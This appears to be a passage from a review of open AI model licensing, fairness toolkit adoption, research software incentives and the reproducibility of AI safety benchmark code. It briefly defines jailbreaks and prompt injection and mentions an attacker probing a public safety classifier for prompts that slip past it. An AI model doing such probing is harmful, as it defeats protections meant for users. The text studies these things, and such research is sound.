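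A model labeled with a permissive license may still be legally risky for a company to use. In 2026, Jewitt and colleagues audited 4,077 models labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the full license text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications built on such models. These licenses require users to pass on the text and notices, which is hard when the developer never supplied them. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that reuse may then fall outside the license, but they are not lawyers, and a court might well accept the label as permission. Many developers evidently accept it, since all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model without the full text, appears in 907 of the applications in the audit.

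Users can ask for clearer terms, but they may wait a long time. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 171 license discussions on Hugging Face model pages. In 52% of them, somebody wanted a license added, and in 21%, somebody asked what the terms allowed. Half were still open when the team collected them, compared with 12% of similar discussions on GitHub. An author could prevent most of these delays by choosing a standard license and including its text.

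### Terms that disappear along the way

Restrictions often disappear from license labels as people build on each other's work, a process that Jewitt and colleagues call license drift. It begins when people fine-tune a model. Across about 320,000 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the license changed in 15%, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Changes from Google's older Gemma terms, for example, were most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT. But people who fine-tune a model can't grant rights they don't have, so a company that trusts the new label could unknowingly break the original terms.

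Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for Python code that loads a Hugging Face model by name, and compared the application's license with the model's for 362,424 such links. They found a conflict in 35.5% of them, usually because the application had a permissive license and the model did not.

That figure depends heavily on how they treated machine learning licenses. Permissively licensed applications that load models under these licenses account for 84.9% of the conflicts, and without those conflicts the rate would be 5.3%. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, which handle such licenses poorly, only 1.1% and 3.2% of links had conflicts.

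Many of the conflicts may not be violations. An application that loads a model by name usually doesn't contain the weights, and its MIT license covers only its own code. Whoever runs it downloads the model from Hugging Face under the model's terms. Whether the developer has broken those terms depends on what the terms require of software that only calls the model. A safer reading of the 35.5% is the share of links where someone who checked only the application's license would miss a restriction.

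Wang and colleagues report at least one license conflict in 52% of supply chains, an even higher figure. But they count an MIT application that uses an Apache 2.0 model as a conflict, because the two licenses treat patents and attribution differently, while Jewitt and colleagues put both licenses in the same permissive category. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time of writing.

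### A safety classifier with three sets of terms

Suppose a university group releases a classifier that detects harmful requests to a chatbot. The code has an MIT license. The group made the weights by fine-tuning a model released under the older Gemma terms, and the training data is under CC BY-NC, a non-commercial license. If a company wanted to use the classifier in a chatbot it sells, its lawyer would have to settle several points.

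| Part | What the lawyer has to settle | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the repository contains the license text and copyright notice that the company must keep | Clear |
| Weights | Whether selling access to the chatbot counts as distributing the model, which would require giving customers the Gemma terms | Depends on the wording |
| Weights | Whether the product involves a banned use | Depends on the wording |
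| Weights | Whether the terms bind a company that received the weights from the university and never agreed to anything with Google | Uncertain |
| Data | Whether the non-commercial condition carries over to the weights | Uncertain |
| Data | Whether the company may retrain the classifier on the data | Risky without the owner's permission |

The Gemma terms restricted sexually explicit content, so the lawyer would need to check whether they allow a classifier to process such content to block it. Even if the university had labeled the whole release "MIT", the lawyer would still have to answer all of these questions.

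The effect of the data's license is the hardest point to settle, and the rules differ between countries. In the United States, it depends partly on whether training on copyrighted material is fair use, a defense that courts judge case by case. The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues notes that in 2025 one court accepted this defense for part of a case against Meta, while another rejected it for ROSS Intelligence, whose product arguably competed with the material used to train it. A safety classifier probably doesn't compete with its training data in that way.

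Jewitt and colleagues treat a dataset's non-commercial license as a conflict that relicensing the model cannot fix. This is cautious because it assumes that the restriction carries over to the weights of a model trained on the dataset.

A cautious company would use the MIT-licensed code but not the released weights, and would train a new classifier on its own data, starting from a permissively licensed model. It would then have to do much of the rebuilding (R) that the weights should have made unnecessary.

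Developers can avoid some licensing problems by choosing different base models and training data. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model trained on a full collection of medical articles, including some under non-commercial licenses. The author found no settled law on whether the weights could have an open license and kept that model private. For the public version, the author fine-tuned an Apache 2.0 model using only permissively licensed articles.

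### Arguments for and against restrictive terms

Some developers choose licenses that restrict harmful uses of their models. Almost all the licenses examined in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) have clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Unlike a permissive license, a license with these clauses may give a developer legal grounds to act against a company that openly misuses a model.

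Some developers restrict their licenses to protect their income. Redis, the company behind the database of the same name, dropped its open-source license in March 2024. According to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), the company explained that cloud providers were profiting from the software while Redis struggled to sustain its business. An author can similarly release a method for research only and sell licenses to companies. This makes sense if companies want the method enough to negotiate, but they are unlikely to want a new, untested method that much.

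The main argument against use restrictions is that they burden careful users more than harmful ones. A license is unlikely to deter someone who wants to generate disinformation, but a company with a legal department has to review every clause. The restrictions may also be hard to enforce. Henderson and Lemley, cited by Jewitt and colleagues, argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile. People who build on a model also rarely repeat its restrictions. In the license drift study, among applications that used models under machine learning licenses, only 0.4% of the licenses were themselves machine learning licenses.

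For most safety methods, the case for license restrictions seems weak. A restriction would hardly stop an attacker from using a public safety classifier to find prompts that get past it, but it might stop a company from using the classifier to protect its users.

Google has moved away from restrictive terms. It said in its *Gemma 4* announcement that it had listened to feedback and was releasing the new models under Apache 2.0. RAIL licenses also seem to have become less common. They covered 24.0% of licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) gives a share of 12.1%, though the two counts may cover different sets of models.

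### Whether a license changes uptake

Licensed releases are more popular, but the license may not be the reason. In *The AI Community Building the Future?*, models with permissive licenses had the most activity, followed by those with restrictive licenses and then those with none. Unfinished models and class exercises often have no license, and few people would use them even with one. The same problem affects the link between licenses and stars in academic repositories, and Fan and colleagues say they were not trying to find causes.

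Models can also become popular without convenient license terms. People had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times by the time Gemma moved to Apache 2.0, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) post on its open-source blog. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with any license information has fallen. However, download counts don't measure how many companies avoided the models.

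Jahanshahi and colleagues came closest to testing whether licenses affect uptake. They followed about 23,600 software projects that switched between permissive and restrictive licenses, comparing the year after each project adopted its first license with the year after it adopted its latest one. Projects that became more permissive had about 10% higher odds of gaining use by other projects than those that became more restrictive.

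Comparing each project with itself controls for stable differences between projects, such as a famous owner. But the study had no control group of projects that kept their license, so the gap could arise because permissive licenses attract users, because restrictive ones drive them away, or both. Owners may also switch to a permissive license as part of a wider effort to attract users. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the team modeled changes in the number of projects, and it isn't clear how it converted those changes into odds. The study also left out adding a license to a project that had none, which is the change that matters most for research code.

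A better test would follow models whose license changed while their weights stayed the same, alongside similar models whose license didn't change. Gemma 4 doesn't qualify, because Google released new models and new terms together. Researchers would also need to count use by companies separately, since a license change could double the number of companies using a model and hardly affect its total downloads.

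## Interviews and adoption data from companies

Citation counts miss most industrial use, so researchers have interviewed engineers, watched them work and searched public code for calls to particular tools. They have also tracked how companies reacted when Google released one machine learning framework and when Meta gave up control of another.

Many of the interviews concern fairness toolkits, which are free software libraries that measure whether a model treats groups of people differently and offer ways to reduce the difference. Two of the best known are AIF360, which IBM developed, and Fairlearn, which came from Microsoft. These toolkits are a useful test of how much packaging can achieve, because their developers turned methods from research papers into documented libraries that anyone can install. Any remaining obstacles are either flaws in the packaging or problems that packaging can't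 solve.

### What product teams needed

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies while the first toolkits were appearing. They asked most of the interviewees to describe fairness problems they had run into, then to imagine facing the same problems with an oracle that could answer any question. They then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' difficulties were.

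Several teams searched the research literature for a way to measure fairness, but often found nothing that suited their product. Many published metrics concern how a model distributes limited opportunities, such as jobs. A team working on image captions had a different problem, since its model often labeled female doctors as nurses.

Published methods also tended to require each person's gender or race, which many teams didn't know. US schools, for example, typically don't let companies collect this information about pupils. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but decided against using it.

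Researchers had mostly treated the training data as fixed and adjusted the model, but product teams preferred to change the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common approach. Better code and documentation would not have solved these problems, because the methods didn't fit the products.

In the survey, 36% of respondents said their team didn't prioritize fairness at all, while 21% said it did so a lot or a great deal. Most interviewees said their employers didn't generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it on their own time. The interviewees were probably more committed to fairness than the average practitioner, because Holstein and colleagues had sought out teams whose products had attracted press coverage about bias.

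Many respondents said they would welcome better tools. Of those who answered a question about tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data, 70% rated them very or extremely useful. But it is easy to call a hypothetical tool useful, and the rating doesn't show that a team would find time to use it.

### Practitioners trying the toolkits

*Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee, 2021) presented a study by Lee and Jatinder Singh of whether these toolkits suited commercial use. They held a focus group, compared six toolkits, interviewed practitioners and ran a survey. Thirunahari's *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* summarizes the gaps they found. The toolkits were hard to learn, to adapt to a particular use and to connect to an existing pipeline, the series of steps that turns raw data into a working model. They covered only part of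 that pipeline and gave little guidance on choosing a metric. Some results were too detailed for users and others too simplified, and colleagues without technical training needed someone to explain them.

Choosing a fairness metric is difficult because metrics can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay it. A model that approves exactly those people treats everyone who would repay alike, but its approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Approving 45 from each group would equalize the rates, but the bank would then reject 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 15 in group B who would not. A toolkit can calculate both measures in a few lines of code. Which one matters depends on the law and on what the bank considers fair.

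Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked 11 industry practitioners to think aloud while they worked with Fairlearn and AIF360, then ran a survey that received between 21 and 56 answers per question. Practitioners had trouble fitting the toolkits into their pipelines, were short of time, and had no defined process for fairness work.

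Participants also copied the toolkits' examples, which can cause unnoticed errors. For instance, someone who adapts a lending example for a hiring product may also copy a metric chosen for lending, and the code will still run. Toolkit developers could reduce this risk by offering examples for several kinds of product and explaining beside each one why its metric suits that product.

### Expected benefit and ease of use

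The interviews suggest that easier toolkits would attract more users, but a larger survey gives less support for this. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase et al., 2024) asked 181 software practitioners how often they used fairness toolkits, whether they intended to use them, and what they thought of them. It then estimated how strongly each opinion was associated with intention and with use, holding the other opinions fixed. A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on an opinion scored half a standard deviation higher on intention or use.

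| Factor | Coefficient for intention to use | Coefficient for actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.47 | Not estimated directly |
| Habit | 0.32 | About 0.45 |
| Organizational support | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Ease of use | 0.06 (not significant) | Not estimated directly |
| Opinions of colleagues and others | 0.01 (not significant) | Not estimated directly |
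| Intention to use | | 0.16 |

The paper reports 0.543 for the link between habit and use, but its test statistic and standard deviation imply about 0.45, so 0.543 is probably a misprint of 0.453.

In the engineer's decision, expected benefit corresponds to p × B, and ease of use corresponds to the work of learning (L) and integrating (I) a method. Taken at face value, the survey implies that authors should spend more time showing that a method works than making it easy to use.

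Ease of use may matter more than this result suggests. Voria and colleagues favored respondents who already knew fairness toolkits well, so anyone who had given up during installation was unlikely to take part. Given its standard deviation, the coefficient for ease of use could also be as high as about 0.23. A confusing toolkit may also make people doubt that it would benefit them, in which case part of the effect of ease would show up under expected benefit.

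The result for habit is nearly circular, since people who use a tool regularly will naturally say that using it is a habit. Habit also can't explain why anyone starts using a toolkit.

### Traces of use in public code

In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (2025) studied the use of fairness toolkits through code rather than surveys, which depend on what people say they do. They searched GitHub in March 2025 for Python code that imports any of seven toolkits, found 1,096 repositories and sorted them by hand.

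| Type of repository | Share |
|---|---|
| Code for reproducing a research paper | 25.1% |
| Teaching material and other academic code | 23.6% |
| Could not be classified | 18.0% |
| Fairness tools | 10.5% |
| General machine learning tools | 7.7% |
| Applied machine learning projects | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 12.4% |

Only 31 repositories were applied projects. Even if every unclassified repository were one too, the share would be about 21%.

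After removing duplicates and projects that didn't really use a toolkit, the team had 20 projects left. Few of these look like professional work. Nineteen have at most two stars, while KServe, a platform for deploying models, has 4,099. Two have what appears to be a course number in their names, and six others began between September and November 2024 and were last changed between 9 and 17 December, which suggests they were student assignments.

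In these 20 projects, developers mostly used the toolkits to measure bias. They usually added the measurements early and then left them unchanged. They seldom used the functions that reduce bias, and when they did, they added them later and soon removed them. Cannavale and colleagues interpret this as a "set-and-forget" approach to fairness, although a one-semester project would show much the same pattern.

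Companies keep most of their code private, so this search can't show how many of them use the toolkits. It does show that public imports of a research tool can come overwhelmingly from other researchers, students and toolmakers. Counting dependent repositories without checking what they are for would therefore exaggerate the use of these toolkits in products.

Maintenance may also affect which toolkits people can rely on. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examines 50 fairness tool projects on GitHub and reports that some are better maintained than others.

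Counting the public projects that depend on a piece of code can also correct a false impression given by stars. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, compared organizations by the activity around their AI repositories. Microsoft led in stars and code changes, but about ten times as many public projects depended on code from Explosion, the German company behind the language-processing library spaCy. Microsoft's software may have more users inside companies, which the data don't cover.

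CSET also explains that a company may pay to package software it gives away because outside users find bugs and some become customers. Microsoft's SynapseML, for example, is a free library for training models on large datasets, and it works readily with the company's paid cloud service. Universities seldom have a product to sell alongside a method, so they have less reason to pay for the same work.

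### Two natural experiments with frameworks

Economists have studied how companies respond to sudden changes in popular frameworks. TensorFlow and PyTorch are both frameworks for building neural networks, and a change to either affects thousands of methods at once.

Google made TensorFlow public in November 2015, which surprised most other companies. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) used LinkedIn records to estimate how many employees at each publicly traded company had AI skills, then compared changes in the companies' market value. Among companies that had already invested in AI, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with a rise in market value of about $11 million after the release. There was no similar pattern for other technical skills, which makes a general rise in technology shares a less likely explanation.

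However, Rock found no matching rise in productivity. He argues that investors expected TensorFlow to make AI skills more common and therefore cheaper to hire, which raised the value of the data and other assets that companies could combine with those skills. People did add AI skills to their LinkedIn profiles much faster after the release, but the study doesn't measure which companies used TensorFlow. The study is evidence that investors saw value in a public framework, but it can't show that releasing code for a single method would lead companies to use that method.

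PyTorch is a different test because its code was already public when Meta gave up control of it. In September 2022, Meta announced that it was handing the project to a new foundation within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The license stayed the same, so other companies gained a say in the project's future but no new rights to use the code.

In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) tracked code contributions to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes Meta's transfer of the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. After the transfer, other companies' participation rose by about 25%. Chip makers accounted for the rise, while cloud providers and companies that build applications contributed about as often as before. Meta's participation rose at first and then fell sharply.

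Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what each company stood to lose. A chip maker has to write code that lets PyTorch run on its chips, and Meta could have dropped support for those chips after the chip maker had done the work. A company that only uses PyTorch depends on the library's standard functions, which Meta was unlikely to change.

The release of ChatGPT two months after the announcement may have contributed to the rise by giving chip makers another reason to support the leading framework. The comparison with TensorFlow, which had no such change of control, partly accounts for this, but chip makers may also have been shifting their effort from TensorFlow to PyTorch. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which he says had no role in the study.

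Yue and Nagle measured contributions to a framework, but a company can use PyTorch every day without contributing anything. They also collected problem reports, which they consider a better sign of use, but left them out because they were studying contributions. Those reports could help show which companies rely on a public project.

### Evaluating products built on language models

More recent interviews show how teams test products built on large language models. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, including designers, engineers and data scientists, between February and May 2025. Most built products on models that other companies had trained. Their testing ranged from "vibe checks", in which someone reads a few outputs and forms an opinion, to more organized procedures.

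The practitioners often collected test results but couldn't turn them into improvements. Suppose a chatbot that answers employees' questions gets 20% of them wrong. The software may have retrieved the wrong document, the instructions to the model may have been unclear, or the model may have misread the right document. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the team doesn't know what to change. Even an evaluation tool that is easy to install can do little to help the team.

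Large companies have similar difficulties. Nahar and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses in a study of Microsoft, summarized by Van der Maden and colleagues. Only 36.3% of respondents reported proper mechanisms for evaluation, and 46.5% said they chose metrics ad hoc.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a reasonable way to deal with unpredictable models, and that teams need help making them more systematic. They propose changes to how teams work, which require no new tools. If they are right, better metrics or another benchmark may address a problem that these teams don't have. But the practitioners were describing how they test their products, which is only indirect evidence of how they would choose between published tools.

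### What packaging can and cannot change

Better packaging can remove some of the obstacles in these studies, but others come from the method or from the company.

| Obstacle | What packaging can do |
|---|---|
| Hard to learn | Remove much of the difficulty with documentation organized by task |
| Poor fit with the pipeline | Accept common data formats and let users call each function separately |
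| No guidance on choosing a metric | Explain what each metric assumes, though the team still has to decide what is fair |
| Results that don't lead to a fix | Report results for each group or component, if the method allows it |
| Missing demographic data | Almost nothing, because the method itself has to change |
| Lack of time | Reduce the time needed |
| No measurable benefit | Include tests on realistic tasks, which can reveal a benefit but not create one |
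| No mandate or reward | Nothing |

The lack of a mandate matters especially for fairness tools, because the people who benefit are often outside the team that does the work. Suppose a fairness check is worth 2 days of work to a team that nobody has asked to run one. With a 0.7 chance that the tool works, the expected benefit is 1.4 days. If a badly packaged toolkit takes 10 days to use and a well-packaged one takes 3, the team will use neither. If the company then requires a check before launching any product, and this makes the check worth 12 days to the team, the expected benefit rises to 8.4 days, which is enough to justify using the well-packaged toolkit but not the badly packaged one.

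In this example, neither a mandate nor good packaging is enough alone. The example may also explain why interviewees complained about usability while the survey by Voria and colleagues found that expected benefit mattered more. People who see no benefit in checking a model for bias don't try the toolkit, so only those who have already decided to check find out how hard it is to use.

Packaging may also help a team keep using a tool. One of Holstein's interviewees wanted fairness to be part of the normal workflow, like the checklist that developers follow for accuracy. Of the roughly 70 people who answered a question about automated fairness tests, only 20% said it was very or completely accurate that their team ran them. If a toolkit plugged into a team's existing automated tests, the team would decide once to install it and it would then run whenever the model changed, though it would be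 of little use if nobody had the job of reading the results.

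## How researchers are rewarded for software

Packaging a method well can take weeks. Surveys suggest that many researchers lack the time and money for this work and get little credit for it from their employers. Journals and conferences have tried to change this with software papers, citation rules, badges and checklists, but the effects so far have been small or uncertain.

### Time, money and credit

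Carver, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, collected answers from 1,149 researchers, nearly all in the United States. The team emailed about 73,000 leaders of federally funded projects, used several mailing lists and asked people to pass the survey on. Fewer than 2% of the project leaders answered, even if every respondent came from that group. Those who answered may care more about software than most researchers do.

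About three quarters of respondents said they had too little time for software training, although just over half said enough training was available. Their grant proposals more often covered new software (342 answers) than maintaining existing software (209 answers).

Few respondents thought software work leads to promotion. Among those who use research software, including those who also write it, 21% (153 of 724) thought people who mainly develop software had opportunities for advancement, compared with 42% (24 of 57) of those who only develop it. About half said their employer considers software in performance reviews or promotions, but software usually counted for little.

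The same survey suggests that researchers document code more for themselves than for newcomers. Of the 101 people who answered a question about documentation, 86% usually commented their code, but only 55% usually wrote a user manual or online help. The practitioners whom Aghajani and colleagues surveyed had the opposite priorities.

Some people who write research code are not listed as authors of the paper. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) matched paper authors to the GitHub accounts that had contributed to the papers' code. In 28.6% of the articles analyzed (6,529), at least one code contributor was not an author. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the matching model missed about 5% of true matches in tests, and an author it missed would be counted as a non-author.

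Brown and colleagues also found that researchers who code have a lower h-index than those who don't, by about 27% for those who code least often and about 62% for those who code most often. The comparison controls for field, number of publications and usual position in the author list, but not for length of career. People who code a lot may be younger, so their papers may have had less time to collect citations.

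### One author's choice

Brown and colleagues report that first authors are more likely than other authors to write the code. In machine learning, the first author is often a PhD student who will soon need a job.

Suppose a student has just published a method and will apply for jobs in a year. The student can spend four weeks packaging the code or working on the next paper. Frachtenberg found a 34% citation advantage for papers with artifacts, and a typical paper without them had 13 citations after 42 months. On the generous assumption that releasing artifacts caused the whole advantage, packaging the code would add 4.4 citations.

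The other numbers are invented for illustration. A tenth of the extra citations arrive before the job application. A paper takes 20 weeks, so four weeks of work is equivalent to a fifth of a paper, or 2.6 citations eventually. Starting four weeks earlier raises the chance that the next paper is accepted before the application from 50% to 70%.

| Expected gain | Four weeks of packaging | Four weeks on the next paper |
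|---|---|---|
| Citations within 42 months of publication | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Citations by the job application | 0.4 | 0 |
| Accepted papers by the job application | 0 | 0.2 |

Packaging code brings more citations in the long run, but a hiring committee is much more likely to notice another paper than a fraction of an extra citation, so a student has good reason to start the next paper instead.

This choice can be bad for everyone else. In the earlier invented example, official code reduced an engineer's total work from 15 days to 7. Three such users would save 24 days in total, more than the 20 working days the student would spend on packaging, but the student gets none of that time back. Many repositories never attract three users, though, and nobody knows in advance which ones will.

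The calculation changes if the student wants a job in industry, where employers may look at public code. A report on a meeting of software researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025), notes that GitHub makes the lack of credit less of a problem for these students. It also notes that many people see developing tools as a "career killer" for those who stay in science. AI agents also change the calculation. If an agent cut packaging time from four weeks to one, the student would give up only a twentieth of a paper.

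Releasing code can also create work later. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (Alrashedy, 2023) studied 309 repositories owned by people who had published software engineering papers. Users' first issue was most often about installing or building the software (36%), so good packaging should prevent some of these requests. Many authors avoid the work by not answering. Even in the 47 repositories whose owner had replied at least once, owners replied to only 41% of issues, after an average of 23 days.

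### Why authors withhold code

Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, surveyed people registered for NIPS (now NeurIPS). *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research* gives the number surveyed as 638. The largest barriers to sharing work were preparation time and intellectual property law. Respondents who shared their work mostly did so for the good of science, while those who kept it private mostly had personal reasons.

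Hicsonmez and colleagues list three common reasons for withholding code, based on their own experience, and they reject the first two outright.

Some authors say they have no time to polish their code. They can release it untidy, since even incomplete code seemed to help Gundersen and colleagues reproduce papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that if the software is messy, the results probably are too, but that seems too harsh, since untidy code can still be correct.

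Others say that their code is unpolished because the developer has left. The reply is that polishing should be part of the developer's job, even for an intern who stays a few months. This is reasonable advice for supervisors, but it doesn't help once the developer has gone. In The Scientist's *How to Fix Science's Code Problem*, the researcher Patrick Mineault says that authors have especially little incentive to clean up code when a departing PhD student wrote it or when they don't plan to reuse it.

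The third reason is that a company objects on legal, security or competitive grounds. Hicsonmez and colleagues call this debatable. They argue that withholding code gains the company only a little time over its competitors if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value.

However, "a little time" can be worth a lot to a company, and Raff often needed weeks or months to rebuild a method from its paper. Coakley and colleagues concede that authors who release code may also lose their lead in follow-up research, which matters to academics too. Companies also have legal reasons to withhold code. It may include software licensed from a supplier or reveal how an internal system works, so a lawyer has to check it before release. If conferences required code from everyone, some companies would probably stop publishing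 the work, and a paper without code is more useful than no paper. For safety methods, authors may also worry about misuse.

Companies' reasons for secrecy may now affect which papers they publish more than what they release with each paper. Coakley and colleagues compared papers with at least one industry author to purely academic papers on seven kinds of documentation, including code and data. Across 378 comparisons by conference and year, industry papers did better in 200 and academic papers in 177, a difference consistent with chance. Industry papers have mostly done better since 2018, while their share of all papers has fallen from its peak. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work they are willing to share.

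### Software citation and software journals

Citations are one way to reward researchers for software. Howison and Bullard (2016) examined how 90 biology articles from 2000 to 2010 mentioned software, and *Understanding progress in software citation* summarizes their results. Of the mentions, 39% had an entry in the reference list. Another 43% were informal, often giving just the software's name, and 19% named the software and its supplier, as papers do for laboratory instruments. Citation indexes would miss these last two kinds of mention.

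In 2016, FORCE11, an organization that works to improve scholarly communication, published principles saying that authors should cite software itself, as they would a paper. *Understanding progress in software citation* tested whether practice had changed, using 210 software mentions from coronavirus articles published since 2016.

| | Howison and Bullard's sample | Later sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions with an entry in the reference list | 39% | 18% |
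| Software whose developers requested a citation | 18% | 56% |
| Mentions that followed such a request | 7% | 13% |

Developers had become much more likely to request a citation, but most authors still didn't provide one. Only three of the 210 mentions cited the software itself. None of the 155 programs had a CITATION.cff file, a standard file that tells people how to cite a program.

The fall from 39% to 18% may not be a real decline, because the samples cover different subjects and many of the later articles date from the first year of the pandemic. The study also checked for citation files in August 2021, when GitHub had only just begun to support them. The principles may have had more effect since then, but the study found no sign that they worked in their first five years.

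Machine learning researchers who use a method usually cite the paper that introduced it, so its authors already get some credit for the code. Better software citation would mainly help people who didn't write that paper, such as those who maintain the code or write a third-party implementation. An acknowledgment is a poor substitute for a citation, and *On credit attribution and research software* (2026), a case study from particle physics, questions whether acknowledgments count at all in decisions about hiring, promotion and funding.

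Software journals let researchers publish a paper about a program, which others can cite like any other paper. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) publishes short papers about research software and requires the code to be in a public repository. McInnes and colleagues published a paper there on their hdbscan package. The Journal of Machine Learning Research has a similar track for machine learning software.

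Publishing a paper about software fits existing habits better than citing software directly. Of the 38 formal citations in the coronavirus sample, 24 were to papers about software. But the author list of such a paper is fixed at publication, so someone who takes over the software later gets no credit from new citations. These counts don't show whether a software paper helps its authors get a job. Researchers could test that by comparing the careers of JOSS authors with those of similar researchers who released software without a paper.

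### Badges for checked artifacts

Some conferences award badges to papers whose artifacts a committee has examined. The usual levels are "available", "functional" and "reusable". Badges could reward authors for good packaging and help users decide which code to trust, but the evidence that they do either is weak. Frachtenberg, for example, found no citation advantage for papers with badges.

A badge also doesn't guarantee that the artifact stays online. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) examined 177 papers that used language models at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, from 2023 to 2025. Artifact links had expired in 2 of the 33 papers with "available" badges (6%), one of which also had a "reusable" badge. Links had also expired in 7 of the other 144 papers (5%), though some of those 144 may never have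 had a link. Language model papers had these badges less often than other ICSE papers (18.6% against 41.4%).

In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) looked for obstacles to reproduction in 640 papers. Of these, 63 had badges, more than half of them from 2025. Subtracting the badged papers from that year's totals allows a comparison with the papers without badges.

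| Problem in 2025 papers | With a badge (34) | Without a badge (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of software, data or models not stated | 50% | 39% |
| Code missing, incomplete or not runnable | 21% | 34% |
| Software or hardware requirements unclear | 12% | 24% |
| Access restricted or license unclear | 18% | 46% |

Only the difference in the last row is too large to be easily explained by chance. Badges may not have caused even that difference, because papers that rely on a company's closed model count as restricted, and their authors may be less likely to apply for a badge. Siddiq and colleagues judged the code by reading the repositories, so some code they marked as incomplete may have worked for the badge committee.

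The missing version numbers are a clearer failure, because a committee could check for them in minutes. But a committee that tests the code soon after submission may miss the problem, because the newest versions still work.

### Checklists and code requirements

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and AAAI, IJCAI and ICML later did the same. ICLR introduced an optional reproducibility statement in 2022. Coakley and colleagues tested whether documentation improved faster after these changes. For each of the five conferences, they compared how quickly the share of papers with each of seven kinds of information rose before and after the change. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, no more than chance would produce (p = 0.84).

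Code sharing was already rising by about five percentage points a year at every conference before the change.

| Conference | Yearly rise in papers with code, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| AAAI | 4.5 points | 4.4 points |
| IJCAI | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
| ICML | 5.7 points | 1.4 points |
| ICLR | 4.9 points | 0.0 points |

Hardware reporting was the exception, improving faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the yearly rise went from 0.8 to 11.7 points. This is probably because authors can describe their hardware in one sentence, so a reminder is enough, while packaging code takes far longer and a checklist doesn't free up time for it.

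The results are good evidence against a lasting acceleration in code sharing, but this test could miss a one-time jump. If a checklist had raised code sharing by 20 percentage points in its first year, the trends before and after could still have the same slope. Zhou and colleagues did find a sharp rise in code sharing at NeurIPS in 2019, although the conference also began encouraging code submission that year. The trend for ICML after its checklist covers only two years.

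Conferences could also require code. VLDB, a database conference, does, but NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR and ICCV only encourage it, and their reviewers don't have to read submitted code. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that reviewers sometimes favor papers that promise code, so authors can benefit before they release any. Some repositories still say "code coming soon" more than a year later.

They propose that, by the time the conference opens, a reviewer check that each link leads to actual software. The proceedings would list only links that pass. Software could do most of the checking, so it would take reviewers little time. The check would catch empty repositories but not folders of unexplained scripts.

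## AI safety methods published with and without working code

AI safety researchers have the same incentives as other researchers, so they also gain little from packaging their code. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well some of that code works and whether papers with working code are cited more. For individual methods, such as training on human feedback or watermarking AI text, the evidence comes from case histories.

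### Code for safety benchmarks

Chu and colleagues found 31 benchmarks, or standard tests, and compared them with 382 other papers on the same subjects. The papers date from November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to November 2024. They cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model reads) and hallucination (falsehoods that a model states as fact).

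Chu and colleagues found official repositories for 87% of the benchmarks and 44% of the other papers. The 44% is the closest thing to an estimate of how often safety methods come with code. Hicsonmez's team could download repositories for 62% of 2024 conference papers, but Chu and colleagues took their links from Papers with Code, which may have missed some. The gap is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers share code less often than others.

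Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, and gave up if they had nothing working after four hours. The team kept the better of the two results. Its percentages imply these counts:

| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 (39%) |
| Ran after repairs | 9 (29%) |
| Did not run | 3 (10%) |
| No code available | 7 (23%) |

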